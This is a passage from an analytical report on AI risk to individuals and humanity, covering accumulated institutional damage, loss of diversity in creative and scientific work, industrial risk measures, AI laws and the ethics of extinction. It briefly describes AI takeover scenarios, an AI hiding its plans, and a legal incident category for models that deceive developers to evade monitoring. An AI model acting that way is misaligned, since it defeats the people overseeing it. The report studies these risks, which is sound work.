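Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made it almost impossible to agree on facts. Criminals break into household devices, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments cannot organize a joint response because few people trust them or one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

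This story differs from a list of bad events because it involves feedback. When a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. The path also differs from gradual disempowerment because institutions break down, whereas in gradual disempowerment they may go on working smoothly without needing people.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how accumulated harm could make a shock more dangerous. Let D be the damage to a society's institutions, from 0 when all of them work to 100 when none do. Each year AI adds some damage and the institutions repair some. The amount they repair depends on how much damage there is and how many institutions still work, so let the yearly repair be 0.4 × D × (100 − D) / 100. Repair is greatest, at 10 points a year, when D is 50, and falls at higher levels of damage because too few institutions still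 work.

| New damage each year | Damage settles at | Point of runaway damage | After a sudden shock of 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15 | 85 | Damage rises to 50, then falls back |
| 9 points | 34 | 66 | Damage rises to 69, then keeps growing |
| 11 points | It never settles | None, since damage always grows | Damage keeps growing |

The first society survives a shock that ruins the second, although the second looked stable beforehand. The effects of small shocks fade less than half as fast in the second society, so slower recovery from similar shocks is a warning sign of feedback.

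To confirm this loop in a real case, researchers would need evidence that AI weakened an institution and that more harm from AI went unchecked as a result. In the case of a local newspaper, they would need to show that it closed because its readers switched to chatbots, and that more AI-generated falsehoods then went uncorrected in that town than in similar towns that kept their newspapers.

### What would make accumulated damage permanent?

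In this calculation, runaway damage becomes permanent only when D reaches 100, because no institutions are then left to repair it. If the second society stopped adding new damage when D had reached 80, its remaining institutions would still repair about 6 points in the following year, and it would eventually recover.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. Covid-19 showed this when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread quickly and widely, but a weaker reason to expect it to last, since economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic. Connection could make recovery harder, because if every country collapsed at once, none could send food or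 engineers to the others. But survivors might still rebuild slowly on their own.

For the damage to be permanent, something would have to prevent people from recovering. Everyone might die, for instance in one of the wars at the end of the scenario. People might lose something irreplaceable that they need to rebuild, such as fertile land. Or a regime or an AI system might take power during the chaos and prevent any recovery that threatened it, which would be a form of lock-in. Each of these is possible, but each needs its own argument, separate from the argument that smaller harms build up.

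Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and how anyone could recognize that a society was approaching one, and calls for simulations and monitoring to find out. Until that work is done, the accumulative path is a plausible account of how AI could gravely damage humanity's development. Whether that damage would be existential depends on whether it would cross one of those thresholds.

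### Divergence

In the cases discussed so far, someone is visibly worse off at the start. Divergence is harder to notice because everyone who uses the technology may be pleased with it.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly chose who would write alone, who could request one story idea from GPT-4, and who could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a published book.

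Stories by people who could request one idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness than stories by people writing alone. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. The writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used a language model to measure how close each story was in content to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and by 0.72 points with up to five. These increases are larger than they sound, because the scores of all the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Writers stayed close to the ideas that GPT-4 gave them.

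Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but writers together produce a narrower range of stories. Because they assigned access to AI at random, they can be confident that it caused both changes. They did not measure whether anyone was worse off. A person who reads one story a month may enjoy better stories, but a person who reads hundreds may tire of how similar they are. The writers all used the same model for a very short task, so the effect on novels could be larger or smaller.

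In the second study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, from early machine learning to recent chatbots, and checked its judgements against human experts’. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

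To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed each paper at a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how wide an area samples of papers covered. Samples of papers that used AI covered an area 4.63% smaller than samples of papers that did not. The studies citing an AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws researchers towards questions that are already heavily studied.

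The 4.63% figure compares two groups of papers and does not show that the range of topics across science has shrunk by that amount. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, and if scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, the total range of topics could have stayed the same or grown. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who adopt AI may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with, although they still had an advantage over non-adopters with similar early careers.

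By contrast, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), which compared the variety of topics in whole fields before and after chatbots became common, found almost no change in physics and mathematics after 2022. Variety fell in computer science, as researchers converged on deep learning and generative AI, and it appeared to fall sharply in health and life sciences. But removing 105 stock phrases eliminated much of the decline in health and life sciences, so those papers had become more alike partly in format.

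Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that AI can also widen the range of subjects that researchers study. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, including many whose structure nobody had determined by experiment. After its release, basic research on these neglected proteins grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' explanation that researchers go where the data are. If that is right, tools that only analyse existing data will concentrate research on fewer subjects, while a tool that produces data about neglected subjects will broaden it.

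To confirm that divergence is happening, an experimenter would have to give AI tools to some whole communities and withhold them from others. Giving them to randomly chosen individuals would show who gained, but could miss the effect on the community, because people without the tools may still change their work in response to those who have them. The experimenter would also have to show that a fall in variety deprived people of something they value, such as discoveries that would otherwise have been made.

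### Models of knowledge collapse

The studies of stories and science measure effects over a limited period. Researchers use mathematical models of knowledge collapse to explore what might happen if the same incentives continued for much longer. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) models a community whose members can learn through traditional research or AI. Traditional research gives access to everything known, including rare and eccentric ideas. AI is cheaper but returns mostly typical ideas. In the standard version of the model, making AI 20% cheaper leaves the community's beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

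This result depends mainly on the assumptions that AI leaves out rare knowledge and that people are slow to notice what they are missing. Peterson points out that people, unlike AI models, can seek out unusual sources if they find them worthwhile, and that this would limit the collapse. AlphaFold and the new mathematical results that Christiano cites are also some evidence against the first assumption, because in those cases AI gave people knowledge they did not have before.

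*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, argues that AI can erode shared knowledge even when its answers are neither poor nor typical. The paper assumes that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows, as when a programmer solves a problem and posts the solution online. If AI gives each person good advice, they make less effort and contribute less. When the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, shared knowledge can eventually disappear, even though each person was right to take the advice.

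This conclusion depends on the assumption that only human effort replenishes shared knowledge. If AI systems also publish what they discover and people can check it, shared knowledge may grow instead. Both models can help researchers decide what to measure, though neither is a forecast. Researchers could track whether people still consult unusual sources, whether people still publish what they learn, and whether AI adds reliable knowledge faster than people stop contributing it.

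### Two errors in reasoning between levels

One error is to infer what is happening to a group from measurements of its individual members. Imagine ten scientists who each study a different topic. With the help of AI, each switches to the same three popular topics. Each scientist's range has tripled, but the group's has fallen from ten topics to three. If each scientist later specializes in a different topic, individual ranges will shrink while the group's grows.

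*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that scientists have worked across a broader range of fields since language models became common. This is good news about individual scientists, but science as a whole could still be narrowing, because they may all be moving into the same fields. Similarly, evidence that pupils or doctors are losing skills does not establish that a society knows less. Finding out requires measuring the whole directly, as the studies of topics across entire fields do.

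The other error is to treat every widespread harm as a threat to the species. Ageing, for example, affects everyone but is still an individual-level harm. A real narrowing of world science would be a species-level loss of development, because no one person could restore the missing discoveries and later generations would have to do without them. It would still not be existential as long as scientists could return to the neglected questions.

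## Measuring risk at each level

Engineers who assess chemical plants and oil platforms measure the danger to one person separately from the danger to a group. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying from a hazard in a year. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* explains that it depends on where people are but not on how many of them are there. Two operators beside the same tank each face the same risk as one operator alone, although the risk to the group is greater. To find a worker's individual risk, an engineer adds up the chances that each possible accident will kill her. If a leak and an explosion each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing her this year, her individual risk is about 1 in 25,000.

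Societal risk is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. Engineers usually draw it as an F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the number of accidents a year that kill at least N people. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10.

Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* compares a hazard that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person with another that has a 1 in a million chance of killing 1,000 people together. Both kill the same number of people in the long run, but most people find the second less acceptable because they are used to individual deaths and are more alarmed by many deaths at once.

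Lewis (2007) reports in *Risk Criteria* that the oil, gas and petrochemical industries broadly agree on how much individual risk is intolerable, but limits on societal risk vary widely. Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets both kinds of limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Under these limits, a member of the public should not normally face a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year, and an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

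According to Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, companies often draw limits on societal risk as two lines on the F–N diagram. Risks above the upper line are unacceptable, and those below the lower line need little further work. Between the lines, a company has to reduce the risk as far as it reasonably can. The slope of the lines depends on how averse a regulator is to large accidents. One regulator may require accidents that kill ten times as many people to be ten times rarer, while a more averse regulator may require them to be a hundred times rarer.

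### One individual risk, two different worlds

Suppose that AI gives each of the world's 8.2 billion people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, which is HSE's limit for the public. The expected number of deaths is 8.2 billion × 1/10,000, or 820,000 a year.

If the risks are independent, as with scattered medical errors and car crashes, about 820,000 people die every year. The standard deviation is about 906 (the square root of 8.2 billion × 0.0001 × 0.9999), so the total is between roughly 818,000 and 822,000 in 95% of years. The chance that everyone dies in the same year is 0.0001 to the power of 8.2 billion, which is a decimal point followed by almost 33 billion zeros and then a 1.

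If the risks are perfectly correlated, each year either everyone dies, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or nobody does. The chance that everyone dies within a century is about 1%.

| | Independent risks | Perfectly correlated risks |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 820,000 | 820,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | About 820,000 | None |
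| Accidents per year that kill at least 1 person | 820,000 | 0.0001 |
| Accidents per year that kill at least 2 people | None | 0.0001 |
| Accidents per year that kill 8.2 billion people | None | 0.0001 |

The last three rows are points on the F–N curves, assuming that each independent accident kills one person. The curves differ greatly, but individual risk and expected deaths are the same in both worlds, so neither measure shows whether there is a risk of extinction.

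Most real risks are partly scattered and partly shared. If half of each person's risk came from scattered accidents and half from one shared event, about 410,000 people would die in a typical year and the yearly chance of extinction would be 1 in 20,000. An analyst therefore has to find out how much of the risk people share, for instance because they all depend on the same system.

Death records do not help with this. A government that estimated individual risk from death certificates would get almost exactly the right answer in the first world after one year. In the second world it would probably estimate zero, because there is a 99% chance of a century without deaths. Even if the yearly risk of extinction were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of a century without extinction. Extinction would leave nobody to record it, so survivors would see no deaths in the record whatever the risk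 had been.

### The far end of the curve

An F–N curve can show a risk of extinction only if it extends to the whole population, and nobody designed the existing limits for that. Suppose we extended HSE's limit so that an event killing ten times as many people had to be ten times rarer. An event that killed all 8.2 billion people would then be tolerable only if it happened less than once in 820 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI, over 10% in ten years, is billions of times higher.

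This is not meant as an actual limit on AI, since HSE was concerned with industrial accidents and no test could confirm such a low frequency. But the estimated risk is so far above the line that moving the line slightly would not change the result. Anyone who thinks AI companies should continue anyway has to dispute the estimate or argue that the benefits justify a far greater risk than other industries are allowed to impose.

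The horizontal axis also barely distinguishes extinction from near-extinction. A plague that left 800,000 people alive would kill 99.99% of humanity, so it would be at almost the same point on the axis as a plague that killed everyone. Humanity fails to survive only if everyone dies, so an analyst should state the probability of no survivors separately.

How much of the probability comes from AI also matters. Benthall (2026) uses a common formula, in which risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability, to criticize warnings about extinction in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. Hazard is the chance of a dangerous event, exposure is the value of what the event threatens, and vulnerability is how much of that value it would destroy. Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard. If AI helped someone design a lethal virus, the direct hazard would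 be the virus, and someone might have designed it a little later without AI.

This is a reasonable demand for precision. If the chance of such a virus in the next ten years is 3% with AI and 1% without it, AI adds two percentage points. The objection is weaker for a takeover, in which the AI system itself is the hazard. Benthall accepts that a takeover is different, but says the risk then depends on how vulnerable people are to domination. He wants researchers to study this vulnerability directly, including whether people could sabotage the system's supplies of energy and components.

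The formula has the same weakness as expected deaths if an analyst reports only the product. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone scores 1/10,000 × 8.2 billion × 1, or 820,000. A hazard that is certain to kill one person in 10,000 scores 1 × 8.2 billion × 1/10,000, which is also 820,000, so the analyst should report all three factors.

### Fair shares of risk and aversion to catastrophe

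Two risks with the same expected deaths can also differ in how fairly they spread the danger. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a preference for spreading risk fairly conflicts with an aversion to catastrophe.

In a world of only two people, Ann and Ben, two policies are possible. Under the first, Ann is certain to die and Ben is safe. Under the second, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the second policy shares the risk equally. It also creates a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does.

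Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) stand for how good it is if nobody, one person or both people die. The first policy is worth u(1), and the second is worth ¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2). Someone who prefers the second must think that u(0) + u(2) is greater than 2u(1). But someone who is averse to catastrophe prefers one certain death to an even chance of none or two, so they must think that 2u(1) is greater than u(0) + u(2), which contradicts a preference for the second policy.

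The result applies to larger populations too. Anyone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and prefers to share risk equally must be "risk prone", meaning they prefer a gamble to a certain loss with the same average. They would have to prefer the 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction to 820,000 scattered deaths every year, because no other gamble with that average is as extreme. Few people who care about fairness would accept this conclusion.

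They can avoid it by denying that only the number of deaths matters. On that assumption, condemning Ann is exactly as good as tossing a coin to decide which of the two will die, since one person dies either way. Yet the coin gives both of them the same chance. Keeney and Robert Winkler allowed for this in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), which distinguishes fairness in the risk beforehand from fairness in the deaths afterwards. The difference is clear if we compare four policies, each with one expected death:

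| Policy | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Equal chances beforehand? | Same fate afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann dies | 0% | 100% | 0% | No | Never |
| A coin decides which one dies | 0% | 100% | 0% | Yes | Never |
| Each has an independent half chance | 25% | 50% | 25% | Yes | Half the time |
| A coin decides whether both die | 50% | 0% | 50% | Yes | Always |

Tossing a coin to pick one victim is fair beforehand and rules out catastrophe, so those two aims are compatible. Fairness afterwards is harder to combine with avoiding catastrophe, because the only policy that guarantees Ann and Ben the same fate also has the highest chance of killing them both, which in their world would be extinction. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) examined six principles of fairness for a society of two and worked out which can be satisfied together.

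Most people seem to care more about avoiding catastrophe than about fairness. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) compares the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with small independent risks to everyone in it, and reports that a majority of people were averse to catastrophe. Nobody knew who the victim would be, so these people could avoid catastrophe without being unfair to anyone beforehand, and the result does not show that they would sacrifice someone they could identify.

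### Why development risks are harder to measure

An F–N curve works for deaths because they are countable events that all carry the same weight. Development losses differ in kind and degree. A pupil who never learns fractions and a man who has lost all his friends have lost different things, which can't be added together as deaths can. Many development losses are also gradual, so there is no accident whose frequency an engineer could plot.

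An analyst could still choose a cut-off and count the people whose loss exceeds it, but the result depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose that an AI tutor lowers the test scores of a million pupils by 0.1 standard deviations (SD) and those of another 100,000 by 1 SD. N is 1.1 million with a cut-off of 0.05 SD, but only 100,000 with a cut-off of 0.5 SD. A count is even less useful for humanity as a whole, because a worldwide tyranny affects all 8.2 billion people whether it lasts ten years or for ever.

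An alternative is to count the years of healthy life lost. Health economists count a year in full health as one and a year of illness as less than one, which puts early death and illness on the same scale. If a year of severe depression counts as 0.6, ten such years are a loss of four healthy years, and the suicide of someone who would have lived another forty years in good health is a loss of forty. But a loss of privacy, friendship or political freedom counts only if it makes people ill or shortens their lives, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as no loss if everyone stayed healthy. Extinction would count only as the healthy years that people now alive would lose, unless the analyst added later generations.

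The best-known index of human capabilities is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which draws on Sen's ideas. It gives a country scores between 0 and 1 for life expectancy, education and income, multiplies them and takes the cube root. Suppose a country scores 0.80 on all three, so its index is also 0.80. If AI then lowers the education score to 0.70 but raises the income score to 0.92, the index rises slightly, to 0.802, and the gain in income hides the loss in education.

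The education score might not even fall, because it is based on years of schooling, which pupils can complete without learning much. The index also doesn't measure political power, so it could rise every year while people grew richer but lost influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. A better index might include exams that pupils take without AI and a measure of whether voters can remove their government. Someone would still have to decide how much each measure counts, and Sen's reasons for leaving such choices to public discussion would apply.

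Reversibility is the measure closest to what makes a loss existential. An analyst can express it as the chance that people will recover within a given time. If a worldwide dictatorship had a 1% chance of ending each year, it would have about a 50% chance of ending within 69 years. It would not be irreversible, but many of the adults alive at the start would never be free again.

However, a reversible loss can be worse than an irreversible one. A wasted school year may harm someone more than an employer learning their medical secret, even though the school can make up for the year and the employer cannot unlearn the secret. For losses to all of humanity, any estimate of the yearly chance of recovery is also a guess, and that chance may fall as machines replace the soldiers and workers who could have resisted.

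Because these measures have different faults, they work better side by side than combined into a single score. Counting healthy years of life suits survival and illness, testing people without AI suits particular abilities, and forecasting whether humanity will recover by a stated date suits losses to humanity.

### Serious incidents and systemic risk in the EU

A company needs to know when it must report a harm, so lawmakers have to set thresholds even where measurement is poor. The lowest of several thresholds in the EU AI Act is for a "serious incident", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of a list of harms. The death of one person or serious harm to one person's health is enough. The list also includes serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights,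 and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. They have 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The Act therefore requires a faster report for some harms at the intermediate level than for a death.

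The Act sets no numerical threshold for "systemic risk". It defines it as a risk that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from harm to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security or to "the society as a whole". According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, developers of these models must assess and reduce such risks "at Union level" and report serious incidents.

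A voluntary Code of Practice makes the definition more specific. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, which range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

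Some development harms to individuals are illegal outright. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age, disability or social situation, in ways likely to cause significant harm. New bans, which set no minimum level of harm, cover AI-made sexual images of real people who have not consented.

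The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left the definitions of serious incident and systemic risk unchanged (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) but postponed many duties. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for one large group of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and education.

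### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 does set a number. The copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a highly capable "frontier" model will materially contribute to either of two results: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

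- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state has since replaced it with California's definition, which appears almost word for word in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. California's own bill started at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Both states roughly halved the number, which suggests that the threshold is a political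 judgement, since a disaster with 51 victims is not different in kind from one with 50.

HSE also uses the number 50, but combines it with a frequency of once in 5,000 years. Instead of a frequency, the two states use the words "foreseeable and material", so one developer may decide that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster is material and another that it is not.

The two laws differ mainly in their deadlines. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York will give them 72 hours once they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Both require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also excludes falls in share prices from property damage, so those losses would not count toward the $1 billion threshold if AI caused a market crash. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according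 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Which cells the laws cover

In the world of independent risks, AI kills 820,000 people a year, but no single incident kills more than one. None of those deaths would count as a catastrophic risk in California or New York, but the perfectly correlated risk could if it involved one of the listed behaviours. The EU's definition of a serious incident could cover each of the 820,000 deaths, but separate reports would not reveal a shared danger that had not yet killed anyone.

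| Example | Cell or level | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot user dies by suicide | One person, survival | Serious incident, if the chatbot led to the death | Not covered |
| A pupil leaves the schoolwork to a chatbot and stops learning | One person, development | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| AI-generated propaganda corrupts a national election | Intermediate level | Can be a systemic risk | Not covered |
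| AI helps someone make a pathogen that could kill everyone | Humanity, survival | Systemic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| An AI system takes over but lets people live | Humanity, development | Systemic risk | Covered only if it also causes enough injury or damage |
| AI gradually replaces people in work and government | Humanity, development | Possibly a systemic risk | Not covered, as there is no single incident |

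Development is less well covered in both places. Other laws, such as the consumer protection laws under which US states are suing OpenAI, fill some of the gaps. None of the three AI laws has a separate category for human extinction. California and New York put it in the same category as an incident that seriously injures 51 people, so the definition alone gives a developer no reason to treat extinction as worse.

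The EU Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. However, its rules for the most capable models call for developers to assess risks that may come from development. It is therefore unclear how far the Act applies to a model that a company never releases, which is the kind of system in Christiano's scenario of a takeover from inside a data centre. California's law is clearer because its definition covers developing and storing a model as well as deploying it, and large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. But both states exclude lawful activity by the federal government.

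Incident reports can help prevent another suicide or cyberattack, but protection against extinction has to come from assessments and early warnings. California and New York list four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers must report this kind even if nobody has been hurt.

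## Choosing when the interests of individuals and humanity conflict

Since the AI laws in California and New York do not treat extinction as worse than a far smaller disaster, companies and governments have to decide for themselves how much more to give up to prevent it, and other people may bear the cost. The four cells of the grid make six pairs, and AI can bring each pair into conflict:

| Cells in conflict | Example |
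|---|---|
| Individual survival and individual development | A care robot stops an elderly woman from going out alone because she might fall |
| Individual survival and species survival | A pause in AI development lowers the risk of extinction but delays cures for people who are dying now |
| Individual survival and species development | Hospitals everywhere leave diagnosis to AI because it saves more patients, until no human can check it |
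| Individual development and species survival | A government monitors everyone's use of AI to stop someone from designing a virus that could kill everyone |
| Individual development and species development | AI advances each scientist's career while science as a whole explores fewer questions |
| Species survival and species development | A world authority strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI becomes a permanent dictatorship |

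Some of these conflicts can be resolved. The robot could go with the woman, and hospitals could have doctors make some diagnoses without AI to keep up their skill. The conflict over monitoring is harder to resolve, because a system that never checks what people ask an AI cannot detect someone asking how to build a virus.

A single policy can also involve several conflicts. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism. A policy meant to protect humanity's survival would then harm its development, as well as delaying cures.

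### Is extinction worse than the deaths it contains?

How much people should give up to prevent extinction depends on how bad extinction would be. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for a very long time.

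With today's population of 8.2 billion, going from peace to the death of 99% of people adds about 8.1 billion deaths, and going from 99% to 100% adds 82 million. By deaths alone, the second step is 1/99 as bad as the first. But if humanity would otherwise last another million years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a century, the second step would also prevent 100 trillion lives.

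Deaths alone do not seem to explain why people fear extinction. As Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will die even if humanity continues, many of them horribly and too early. Unlike in an extinction, other people will outlive them.

In 2025 Torres sorted views on the badness of extinction into three families. Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths and suffering involved in how it happens. Further-loss views hold that it is worse than that because it also prevents something valuable, such as future happiness or the continuation of science and art. Pro-extinctionist views hold that a world without people would be better than one with them, usually because it would contain no human suffering. People who hold these views can still oppose killing anyone, and may hope that people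 will choose to have no children.

These views lead to different verdicts when extinction involves no killing. Suppose that people find AI companions so satisfying that they freely stop having children, and the last generation lives out its life in comfort:

| View | AI kills everyone | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the deaths and suffering | Bad only if it makes someone suffer |
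| Further-loss | Terrible, and worse than the deaths alone | Bad, even if nobody suffers |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible as a way to die, though the empty world would be better | Good, if it causes little suffering |

All three views therefore give people a reason to prevent AI from killing everyone. They differ over how much more it is worth sacrificing to prevent a disaster that kills everyone than to prevent one that kills almost everyone.

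### Humanity as something worth preserving

Anyone who holds a further-loss view has to explain what the loss is. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick compares two answers. One is that we have reason to maximize the number of happy lives ever lived. This conflicts with the intuition of neutrality, the common belief that adding a happy person does not in itself make the world better. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child do not seem to have made the world worse, even if the child would have been happy.

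The philosopher John Broome objects that the intuition of neutrality is "greedy" because it can cancel out real harms. If adding people makes the world neither better nor worse, then a policy that adds people and also hurts some existing ones may count as neither better nor worse overall, even though the only people it affects for certain are worse off.

Frick himself argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable in itself and not only for what it produces. The right response to something with final value is to sustain it. Someone who values tigers wants the species to continue but need not want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, Frick can say that the deaths of the last 1% of people in Parfit's comparison do a special kind of damage without saying that people have a duty to fill the future with happy lives.

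This answer fits many people's views on extinction, but it does not determine how many living people we may sacrifice to keep humanity going. It also depends on what counts as humanity, and *‘Humanity’: Constitution, Value and Extinction* notes that Frick leaves this question open.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong. It would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilization, make existing people suffer or die, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two because she applies contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person by principles that no one could reasonably reject. On this view, people who will never exist cannot reject a principle, and the end of civilization matters only through its effects on particular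 people.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that neither Frick's nor Finneron-Burns's theory rules out a claim to be brought into existence. If possible people have such claims, a contractualist too could object to extinction on behalf of the children who would never be born. Awkwardly, a couple who decide against having a child would then have to answer that child's claim, even when extinction is not at stake.

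The dispute matters less for an AI takeover than for voluntary childlessness. If a company took a large risk of killing everyone, eight billion people could object on their own behalf, which is enough for a contractualist to call the company's action wrong.

Living people also have a reason to care about later generations. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that the survival of humanity matters more to us, in one specific sense, than our own survival. We know that we will die, yet we still care about our work and our communities. Scheffler thinks we would find it much harder to see them as important if we learned that humanity was about to disappear. A cancer researcher might see little point in starting a project that nobody would live to finish.

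This would make the approach of extinction bad even on an equivalence view. But the argument depends on people knowing what is coming, and a sudden takeover by an AI system that had hidden its plans would give them no time to become demoralized.

### How people judge Parfit's case

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They surveyed 2,507 people in three samples, drawn from the British public, the American public, and British students. Participants compared three outcomes (no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone) and said whether the step from the first to the second or from the second to the third was worse.

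Participants thought that people should prevent human extinction but, as Parfit predicted, most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. This result is more striking because the catastrophe killed 80% of people rather than 99%, so extinction meant the deaths of another 20% of people instead of 1%.

More people found extinction uniquely bad when the question was about an animal species, or when humanity died out because nobody could have children, which involved less direct harm. More people also gave this answer when the researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences, and most did when told that the survivors would build a utopia.

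Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the future. This is plausible, since replacing killing with sterilization removes the deaths that would otherwise hold people's attention. The results from prompting are weaker evidence, because a prompt may suggest which answer the researchers want. People might also care about a promised utopia but care little about an ordinary future. The experiments suggest that a government could not assume its citizens already shared Parfit's view of extinction, though they do not settle whether he was right.

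### Bostrom's case for accepting some risk

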